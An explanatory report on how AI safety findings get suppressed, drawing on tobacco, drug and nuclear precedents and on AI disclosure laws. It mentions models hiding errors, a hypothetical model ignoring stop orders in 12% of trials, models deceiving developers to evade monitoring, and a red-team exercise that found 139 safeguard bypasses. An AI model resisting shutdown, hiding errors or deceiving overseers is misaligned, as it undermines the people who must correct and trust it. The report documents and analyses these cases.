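# Keeping AI safety findings on the public record when someone may want them buried

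## What it means to suppress a finding

An AI safety finding is an evaluation result, risk assessment or incident report that bears on whether an AI system is safe. AI companies produce many of these findings, governments produce or pay for others, and either may prefer that nobody reads the unfavorable ones. Suppression means stopping, delaying or altering a finding's release because of its content, rather than because it is wrong or dangerous to publish. Much of the research on suppression concerns public health and environmental science, where scholars have surveyed and interviewed affected scientists. The methods of suppression those scientists describe would also work on AI safety findings.

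### Where AI safety findings appear

In an AI evaluation, the evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, scores its behaviour and reports how often it succeeded or misbehaved. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, says evaluators should also state at least the purpose of the test, their method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest.

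Developers gather many of their results in a system card, which they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, their tests and its safeguards. Their own employees write these documents. David Robinson, who had quit OpenAI by early October 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a risk report, which is wider in scope, a developer estimates how much harm its models could cause and assesses whether its safeguards are good enough.

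An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, including models that hid errors, under a new framework for reporting misalignment, or behaviour the developer did not intend (The Irish Times, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). The company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). The OECD's monitor separates AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly cause it. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is classed as a hazard because nobody had yet reported harm. A list limited to incidents would likewise omit a failed safety test that harmed nobody.

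### The life of one finding

Suppose an outside evaluator, an organisation separate from the AI developer, tests whether the developer's new model obeys an order to stop. A funder pays for the work, and the developer gives access to the model under a contract. In each of 100 trials, a researcher starts the model on a task and orders it to stop halfway through. The model keeps working in 12 trials, while the developer's policy tolerates 5 failures in 100. The true failure rate probably lies between 7% and 20%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result, and the model has failed.

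This finding is easiest to stop before the test. The funder can decline to pay, the developer can refuse access, and the evaluator's director can move the researcher to another project. Nobody has to give a reason, and there is no document to request later. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, lists research ideas among the targets of suppression and calls this form perhaps the hardest to measure. A developer can also allow a test but leave too little time for it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has summarised 16 anonymous cases from 2025 and early 2026, including an account of safety evaluations for flagship models shrinking from months to days. AIWI worked from public reports and did not check them with the companies. A company might also cut testing simply to launch sooner, which is careless but not suppression.

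Suppression sometimes keeps a researcher from proposing a test at all. Martin (2012), in *Suppression of Dissent*, distinguishes direct suppression, in which a powerful group acts to stop or penalise someone, from indirect suppression, which works through that group's control of employers and other institutions. People who see a colleague get into trouble may also become more cautious. Delborne cites Joanna Kempner's interviews with thirty US National Institutes of Health scientists whose research had come under political attack. Half later removed controversial words from their proposals, and about a quarter avoided controversial topics altogether.

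Once the trials have begun, the developer can withdraw access and the funder can end the grant. Either can also press for a different test. If the evaluator agrees to count only the trials in which the model carried on for more than five minutes, 12 failures might become 3. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published trials on diet, exercise, smoking and similar behaviour, which asked about seven kinds of interference by funders. Two of the roughly 100 who answered said a funder had demanded changes to methods or analysis that were likely to produce a result it wanted.

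At the writing stage, a manager can change how a report describes a result without changing the data. "The model ignored stop orders in 12% of trials, more than twice the developer's limit" becomes "the model followed stop orders in the great majority of trials", which is also true. Six of the trial authors reported that a funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, and three said a funder had asked them to leave out unfavourable findings. In a 2015 survey of Canadian federal scientists, which McCrabb and colleagues cite, 24% said that in the previous five years someone had asked them to exclude findings from a report.

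Findings are often suppressed without anyone asking for it. Saikkonen and Väliverronen (2022), in *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, interviewed ten environmental scientists with experience of Finnish government research, chosen because they had faced attempts at suppression. Ten people chosen this way cannot show how common the practice is, but they described in detail how managers learned what ministries and corporate partners wanted to hear and acted on it before anyone asked. One manager rejected the researchers' letter to a newspaper because it might endanger funding.

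The draft on stop orders now goes to the developer, whose contract gives it prepublication review. This is the right to read the text before release, and it sometimes includes the power to cut passages or block publication. A developer without a veto can still delay publication by repeatedly asking for more comments. One Finnish interviewee described a three-year project in which the forestry industry had provided much of the funding and expected results it could use in marketing. When the results were unfavorable, the partners held workshop after workshop without making progress.

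Vague rules make this kind of delay easy. *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) examined research that UK government departments commission from outside. Some witnesses feared that officials could use uncertainty about a report's format and review to hold it back on purpose. Sedley, a former appeal judge, recommended that departments settle the format, the review and its timing when they commission the work.

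Governments can also suppress a report when it is due for release. They can classify it, decline to publish it if they own it, as NIST, the US standards agency, did with a report on AI testing, or delay it until after the decision it might have influenced. Sedley cites a 2007 case in which the home secretary withheld research that failed to support a plan to deny visas to spouses if either partner was under 21. In the United States, CSLDF and Sabin Center (2021), two groups that work on climate law, counted 153 entries involving censorship in their Silencing Science Tracker, close to half of the total. Officials had removed key data from reports, blocked whole reports and kept scientists from speaking about their work.

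Even a report published unaltered needs someone to announce it. An interviewee in Finland observed that people who cannot control a result can still control the press release, and that a busy researcher may approve a softened version without much thought.

Authors can also be pressured through retaliation, which is a penalty, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, for making a report. Retaliation can look like routine administration. Delborne recounts the case of David Lewis, a US Environmental Protection Agency scientist whose published research challenged the safety of spreading sewage sludge on land. The agency denied Lewis a promotion after applying ethics rules about the print size of a disclaimer, and the US Department of Labor found its action discriminatory and unlawful. Some of the Finnish scientists thought written codes of conduct helped, because a researcher can challenge a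 manager who breaks a clear rule.

Other cases are harder to classify from outside. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly passed material to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company was enforcing confidentiality if it would have dismissed them whatever the material contained, but the dismissals were part of an attempt at suppression if it acted because the material was damaging.

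Suppose the report on stop orders is published. Five years later, a reader follows a link to it and finds nothing, because the developer has rebuilt its website, or finds a revised version that doesn't mention the changes. Asking the report's owner may not help. When Sedley's inquiry sent information requests to UK departments, the Foreign Office and the Department of Energy and Climate Change did not know what research they had commissioned.

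### How common it is

Of the trial authors who responded to McCrabb and colleagues, 18% reported at least one of the seven kinds of interference. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. Only half of the authors approached took part, so the true share among all those approached could be anywhere from 9% to 59%. None of the respondents with industry funding reported interference, but the sample is too small to rule out interference by industry funders. In a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists by Driscoll and colleagues, which the same paper cites, 34% of respondents in government, 30% in industry and 5% in universities reported suppression. The industry figure is more relevant to AI, where so many findings come from a developer's own staff.

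### What suppression is not

Publication bias is the tendency for positive or striking results to be published more often than negative ones. It requires no plan, since authors don't submit dull results and journals reject them. *Dealing with the positive publication bias* treats deliberate obstruction by sponsors and drug companies as a separate problem. Publication bias and deliberate suppression are hard to separate, because a result withheld for being dull is also withheld because of its content. The difference is clearest when the person withholding a result stands to lose if others read it.

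Ordinary causes of delay, such as an author's illness or busy reviewers, would slow a good result as much as a bad one. Sedley considers waiting for a journal a weaker excuse, because the department can put the finished report online in the meantime.

Correcting errors is also legitimate. If a reviewer finds that the scoring script miscounted and the model carried on in 4 trials, not the 12 reported, the evaluator should correct the report and tell readers what changed. A reviewer who only doubts the method has a weaker case for delaying the report. Sedley suggests publishing the doubts together with the research.

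Some details are dangerous to publish. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets and methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and to hold back some test questions so that developers cannot train on them. It still wants a general description of the test to be public. The evaluator in the imagined case could keep the exact prompts secret but still publish the 12 failures.

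Whether a finding was suppressed depends on motive, which outsiders rarely see. Delborne borrows Martin's double standard test, which checks whether a dissenting scientist was treated differently from others with a similar record. For an AI finding, the equivalent question is whether the same people would have cut or delayed the report if the model had passed. A developer that reviews most evaluations in three weeks but takes five months over this one should explain the delay. Martin accepts that the test cannot prove suppression in any particular case. It also doesn't show whether the finding is correct. Delborne gives the example of parapsychology researchers, who did face a double standard, though that is no reason to believe their claims.

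### Two hard cases

If the funder appoints a new director with other priorities and the report on stop orders is left in a shared folder, the report has been neglected rather than suppressed, because nobody objected to its content. Sedley, a judge, found good evidence of delay in UK government research, some of it political, but no recent evidence of indefinite suppression. Rutter writes in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy* that Sedley had expected a plot and found mostly disorganisation.

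But loss of interest is also a convenient excuse. Sedley heard a suggestion that incoming governments sometimes send research commissioned by their predecessors straight to the National Archives. Neglect is the likely explanation if the new director shelved every report from the previous regime, but not if the director published the favourable ones. The public loses the same information either way, and Sedley thinks delay can do as much damage as permanent suppression. That is a good reason to write a duty to publish into the contract, since the duty applies without anyone having to prove a motive.

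Suppose the developer runs ten safety tests and publishes a summary of the nine that the model passed. Every sentence in the summary is true. If the developer left out the tenth test because the model failed it, this is suppression, because the omission alters the finding. Lack of space is a poor defence, since the summary had room for the other nine results. If the developer left the test out for security reasons, it can publish a redaction statement, a note on whether the removed material mattered to the report's conclusions. If the full report is online next to the summary, the summary is still misleading, but the finding is public.

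### What a sound public record provides

A reader who wants to rely on the public record needs five things from it.

- People know that the finding exists. Otherwise nobody can ask for it. Sedley recommended a central register of all research that the UK government commissions from outside.
- People can read it. A title in a register is of limited use if the developer keeps the text.
- People can trust that nobody has altered it. A developer that controls the only copy can turn "12 trials" into "a small number of trials" after publication.
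- People can date it. If the developer knew about the failure before it launched the model, that matters to customers, regulators and courts.
- People can tell what is missing. They need to know that there were ten tests in order to notice that the summary covers nine.

The last is the hardest to provide, because a list of publications looks the same whether or not anything is missing. Only four of 24 UK departments kept central records of the research they commissioned and published, according to The Conversation's *Government buries its own research and that's bad for democracy*. Some gave the public a list of published studies without saying whether it was complete. McCrabb and colleagues had the same problem in their survey. They found their respondents through published trials, so they could not reach anyone whose trial a funder had buried completely.

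## How safety research was buried in tobacco, medicine and nuclear power

Surveys can estimate how often funders interfere with research, but they rarely show how a finding stays hidden for years. Four older cases are documented well enough to trace a finding from its discovery to its release: nicotine research in the tobacco industry, a comparison of thyroid drugs, a US study of reactor accidents and a design flaw in Soviet reactors.

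### Tobacco companies' research on nicotine

Between 1962 and 1984, employees of British American Tobacco (BAT) and its US subsidiary, Brown and Williamson, studied how nicotine acts on the body, according to *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), part of a series in the medical journal JAMA. In a 1963 memo quoted in Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II*, a Brown and Williamson researcher told BAT that a cigarette's nicotine level probably correlated with its popularity. The company was already trying to breed tobacco with any level of nicotine it wanted.

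The tobacco industry publicly denied that there was a problem. On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before a House of Representatives subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*, 1998). They also called the evidence that smoking caused cancer and heart disease inconclusive, according to the encyclopedia entry *Documents*.

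Lawyers did much to keep tobacco companies' research private. Smokers who sued a cigarette company could use its research to show that it knew of the danger. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's documents, but confidential communications with lawyers are usually exempt, so a company has a reason to route awkward research through its legal department. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) examines how Brown and Williamson's attorneys responded to the threat of such lawsuits. Lawyers also helped choose which outside scientists' projects the industry funded, as *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) describes.

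The papers became public because Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown and Williamson, copied them. On May 12, 1994, four weeks after the testimony, Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) received a box of 4,000 pages from "Mr Butts", a cartoon character who stands for the tobacco industry, as Glantz recalls in *Stubbing out the truth* (1996). The papers covered more than thirty years of the company's activities, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (University of California Press). Brown and Williamson went to court to get them back, but the university kept them, and they later became part of an online archive of tobacco documents.

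Glantz and several colleagues published their analysis in JAMA in July 1995. Besides the anonymous box, they had papers from Congress and from a former BAT officer (*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, 1995). That November the television network CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown and Williamson research executive, because it feared the company would sue. It broadcast parts of the interview early the next year.

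The oldest nicotine research was 32 years old when the box containing it arrived. Nobody can say how many people the delay harmed. The US Surgeon General had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so some evidence of that danger was already public. The companies were further ahead of public knowledge on addiction, which the Surgeon General did not formally attribute to nicotine until 1988. In the meantime, people took up smoking without access to the companies' research on why it was hard to stop, and smokers who sued could not use that research as evidence.

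### Betty Dong's comparison of thyroid drugs

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone in people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated a US market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that rival products were not equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at UCSF, to compare Synthroid with three competitors. Flint and Dong both expected Synthroid to do best, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997). Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, which later accepted Dong's paper on the comparison.

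Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) gave 22 women with underactive thyroids each of the four products for six weeks at a time, in random order. The main investigators did not know which product each woman was taking. By the end of 1990 it was clear that the four products met the general criteria of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbed about the same amount of each at about the same rate.

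Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, received all the data and spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of defects, including failures to take steps that the agreed protocol did not require, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong's team sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994, and the journal accepted it after five experts reviewed it. Dong withdrew it 12 days before its scheduled publication in January 1995.

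The contract Dong had signed in 1988 stated that the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. University rules forbade such a veto and allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if it wanted to file a patent. But until 1993 the university did not generally require a central review of these contracts, and Dong had assumed that the clause was routine. One university lawyer told Dong that it was unlikely to cause trouble, but a later one warned that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. The prospect of a lawsuit without the university's backing deterred them, so Boots never had to test the clause in court.

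After Dong's paper was withdrawn, company employees published the UCSF data without crediting the people who collected it. They reached the opposite conclusion after adjusting the figures in a way that Dong's team considered inappropriate. The lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed the article.

The *Wall Street Journal* made the dispute public in April 1996. In November the FDA told the company, now called Knoll after a takeover, that it had promoted Synthroid unlawfully. The agency noted that Knoll had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll agreed that month to stop blocking the paper, and *JAMA* published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

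The delay lasted more than six years and mostly cost people money. Dong's team estimated that switching from Synthroid to the alternatives could save $356 million a year. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), this estimate assumed that half of all levothyroxine prescriptions would be for generics. The newspaper put the total cost of the delay to consumers at more than $2 billion. Actual savings might have been smaller. Rennie concedes that one hormone measure varied between individual patients, which could make a doctor reluctant to switch someone already on treatment.

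The company's president, Carter Eckert, said it had stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk. Rennie finds it hard to believe that the company would have fought so long if Synthroid had come out ahead. Martin's double standard test applies here too, and the evidence is unusually good because Boots had approved the study's design and inspected the work about three times a year without raising a serious objection until the results came in. The company also had a financial reason to delay publication. In March 1995, two months after Dong withdrew the paper, the chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion.

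Few of the people who might have helped were independent of the company. The American Thyroid Association got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, and its members narrowly voted down a motion to ask Knoll to allow publication. But at the same meeting they voted to ask drug companies in general to drop clauses that let them block publication, an early step towards the contract standards that followed cases like this one.

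### The update of WASH-740

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 WASH-740, a study done for the AEC by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The study informed a law under which the government insured the industry against such an accident. In 1964, three years before the law was due to expire, a member of Congress asked for an update to the study. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes what happened next.

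The new estimates were much worse, mainly because reactors had become several times larger and held more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and there was a large hole in the building around the reactor. By one estimate, as many as 45,000 people could die. The team also calculated damage of $17 billion and serious contamination over as much as 100,000 square kilometres.

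It was much harder to say how likely this was. A contractor looked at about 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. That is roughly the lowest limit so short a record can support, because an event that has not happened in 1,500 tries could still have a rate of up to about 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. The figure was only an upper limit, but it would have looked terrible in print. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that with 1,000 reactors, that rate would allow two major accidents a year.

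The AEC needed a frightening estimate to justify renewing the insurance, but it feared that opponents of nuclear power and the coal industry would use the numbers. The Brookhaven scientists soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge, suggested publishing a short summary without damage figures, then a technical report months later. Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, whose chairman urged the AEC to send Congress a brief letter instead.

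John Palfrey, one of the AEC's commissioners, objected that the AEC would look bad if it treated reactors as safe enough to build near cities but too risky for their owners to insure, and worse if it also hid the study. He eventually gave way. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate, but gave no figures. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study.

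When David Pesonen, an antinuclear campaigner, asked for a copy of the study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". The reply was misleading but hard to disprove, because the AEC had left the study as a set of drafts. Pesonen knew about the work from a speech Palfrey gave in 1964. He accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing it, and the AEC repeated its answer.

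The drafts stayed unpublished for eight years. The AEC turned down a request from Senator Mike Gravel, though it promised him a new study. In 1973 Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue, and the AEC's leaders concluded they had to release the material. WISE International, a campaign group, instead attributes the release to a freedom of information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

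Walker thinks the AEC did not deprive engineers of any vital new insight into reactor safety. The harm was to public debate, because Congress extended the insurance law for ten years in 1965 without having seen the damage estimates, and residents near proposed plants did not have them either.

The AEC reasonably worried that people would read a worst case as a prediction. Norman Rasmussen, the engineer who led the successor study, called the old upper-limit calculations "far from reality". But the AEC could have published the estimates with a warning that they were not predictions. It was also too confident that accidents were unlikely. Its experts had long spoken of odds of one in a million, but in 1974 Rasmussen's team put the overall accident probability at 1 in 17,000, about 60 times higher. The team did expect the consequences to be limited.

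### The control rods of the RBMK reactor

The RBMK was a Soviet power reactor that used water for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. To slow the reaction, operators lowered control rods that absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below them. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod came down and the graphite pushed that water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up.

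An emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a surge of power if most of the rods were fully raised. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. A second flaw made the surge more dangerous. Under some conditions, extra steam in the cooling water also sped up the reaction.

Soviet engineers had warnings about both problems. The main account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which a safety advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its earlier findings and reprinted two Soviet investigations. In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactivity and exposed weaknesses in the reactor's design. A ministry commission recognised these weaknesses and called for more work on the emergency shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and the people in charge of running RBMK plants did not learn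 the real causes.

Engineers measured the control rod effect in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl in Ukraine. This time the chief designer informed the other RBMK plants, promised to change the rods, and recommended a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. Neither measure was adopted, and the advisory group concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many of those responsible seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

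The operators' instructions did not include the warning. Operators had rules about how many rods to keep in the core, but they thought these were for keeping power evenly distributed. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that the reactor's documentation did not mention that, with too few rods in the core, the emergency system could speed up the reaction instead of stopping it.

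On April 26, 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a test with almost all the control rods withdrawn, and an explosion destroyed the reactor. The advisory group could not be certain what started the power surge, but thought inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor.

Within about six weeks of the Chernobyl accident, reports to the Soviet government commission had identified several of the reactor's design defects. Yet when Soviet experts presented the accident to the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the fault in the control rods. Western analysts began to suspect the rods when the Soviet account did not fully explain the power surge. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. In 1991 a Soviet commission finally set out in detail what the designers had known, and the IAEA's safety advisory group then withdrew some of its criticism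 of the operators.

The rod flaw took about four years to become public, and what really happened at Leningrad took about sixteen. The harm was far greater than in Dong's case. By August 1986 the Chernobyl accident had killed 31 people, left 203 others with acute radiation sickness and forced 135,000 to leave their homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. Those figures do not include later cancers. The Soviet commission thought the changes proposed after the 1983 measurements might have prevented the accident.

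Not all of this was suppression. The false explanation of the Leningrad accident and the omission in Vienna look deliberate, though no document records the motive. The failure to act after 1983 looks more like neglect. The designer sent out the warning, but nobody made sure that anyone acted on it.

### How often researchers report suppression

Four cases cannot show how common suppression is. In a 2006 survey of Australian public health researchers, 21% of respondents said a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years. Only 46% of those approached took part, so the share among everyone approached could be anywhere from about 10% to 64%.

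Times Higher Education's *Government funders 'suppressing health research'* (2021) compares this result with the similar one from McCrabb and colleagues. The article also reports that governments are far more inclined than companies to bury research, but that survey's industry-funded group is too small to support the claim.

Rennie discusses a larger survey, by Blumenthal and colleagues, of 2,100 university life scientists. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of the 410 who reported such a delay, 28% (about 5% of the full sample) said it was meant to slow the spread of undesired results. Some of them may have been holding back their own disappointing data, with no sponsor involved.

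Research contracts show whether a sponsor could suppress findings, regardless of anyone's view of a dispute. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked about agreements at research centres that universities ran with industry, and found that 35% allowed the sponsor to delete information from a publication, 53% allowed it to delay publication and 30% allowed both, so 58% allowed at least one. Government agencies use similar terms. *An end to suppressing public health information*, an article about Australian research, describes standard contracts that give the agency a veto and that researchers must accept or decline as written. These clauses don't show how many sponsors actually suppressed a finding.

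Surveys of researchers' experiences have the opposite weakness, because they depend on each person's own account. A scientist may mistake fair criticism for suppression, and Boots always presented its objections as scientific. Others may never learn that an official softened a summary of their work. People with a grievance have more reason to respond, and those under a confidentiality clause have a reason not to. One of Dong's co-authors stayed away from the thyroid association's debate on their paper partly because the contract forbade him to discuss it.

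### Why the known cases are a biased sample

When suppression succeeds, it leaves no public record. Researchers know about the tobacco papers because a paralegal copied them, and about the rods because a reactor exploded. Dong had a finished paper that a leading journal had accepted. Pesonen knew what to ask for because a commissioner had mentioned the study in a speech. If the AEC had refused to begin the update, it would have had no drafts to release in 1973.

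Known cases overrepresent findings that were written down, seen by many people or followed by disaster. A test that a manager cancelled after one worrying result is much less likely to be known.

The known delays are misleading for the same reason. A finding that is still secret may already have been hidden for forty years, but nobody can include it in the average delay. Researchers also can't work out from famous cases how often a leak or a threatened lawsuit succeeds, because many of the failures are unknown. To find out, they would need to compare a list of studies compiled before the results were known with what was eventually published.

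## What AI developers and governments must disclose, and what they have held back

A US developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). No federal law specifically covers AI incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, but a failed test usually leaks no data and costs investors nothing. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that conceals known dangers from its customers.

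### What the law requires as of December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have gone further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original rules with ones close to California's. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out detailed deadlines.

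| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
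| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

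In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The fines in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California and New York share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Two of them count only if someone dies or is injured, either because the developer lost control of a model or because somebody tampered with or stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which can apply before anyone is harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception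 happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The model that ignored 12 of 100 stop orders would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the evaluator had set up the trials to test for this behavior. The developer might have to mention the result elsewhere. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to publish the evaluators' own reports. If it keeps the model for internal use, it must send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, and these summaries are not made public.

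SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from California's public records law. It also protects the employees who make those reports from retaliation. The California Legislature justified the exemption by arguing that releasing the records could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason for secrecy during an emergency, but the exemption has no end date, so the state can still refuse a journalist who asks for a report ten years later. The state can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, so some officials outside the emergency office may read them.

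Developers can also cut passages from the documents they must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the uncut version for five years. This is weaker than a redaction statement, because the developer doesn't have to disclose whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. The tobacco companies' nicotine research, Dong's thyroid study and the reactor accident estimates all took longer than five years to come out. New York copied the redaction rule and the five-year period.

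The two states differ more on timing. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, so a company that is slow to recognise one gets more time. In New York the period can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its managers have not yet concluded that one has. The New York office can also consider adding publication requirements by regulation.

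California's SB 53 and New York's law both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the state approves the federal rule. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California might not. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

In the EU, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that sign the code promise a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They also send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model, but must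 publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it could leave out some of the most capable systems.

Three bills in the US Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, and the FRONTIER Act would use independent verifiers without setting binding federal safety standards.

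### The NIST report on AI vulnerabilities

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The targets included Meta's language model Llama and a video avatar generator from Synthesia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when users asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The exercise also tested NIST's framework of AI risks, and some of the framework's categories were reportedly too vague to use.

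The report was complete, but NIST never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials may have acted without an order, guessing what their new superiors would dislike, much as the Finnish research managers did. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

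This is moderate evidence of suppression. Several people gave the same explanation, but anonymously, and The Decoder cites no internal document confirming it. One participant suspected a more specific motive, hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration's July 2025 AI action plan called for NIST to remove that subject, misinformation and climate change from its framework.

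A more innocent theory is that the government neglected the report because its interest had shifted from the exercise to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. But the same action plan called for this kind of testing, which makes that theory less convincing. Security would not justify withholding the whole report either, since NIST could have published the types of failure without the prompts that caused them. Some developers had a chance to learn about the flaws because company representatives attended the exercise, but their customers had no such chance.

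### OpenAI's economic research

The dispute at OpenAI is about its research on how AI affects work and the economy. Most of that research does not produce safety findings in this report's sense, but the case is useful because the researchers worked for the company whose products they studied. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative results, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over the issue.

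One was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Before leaving, he reportedly wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was in effect OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team's head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and became known for political damage control. The team under Chatterji published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

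The pressure Cunningham described could act at several stages, from choosing questions to deciding whether to publish, which makes it hard to prove. Gizmodo does not identify a paper that OpenAI blocked or a draft that managers changed. The reporting line gives the company a motive to favour good news. A flattering estimate is consistent with that motive, but a neutral team could have published the same estimate.

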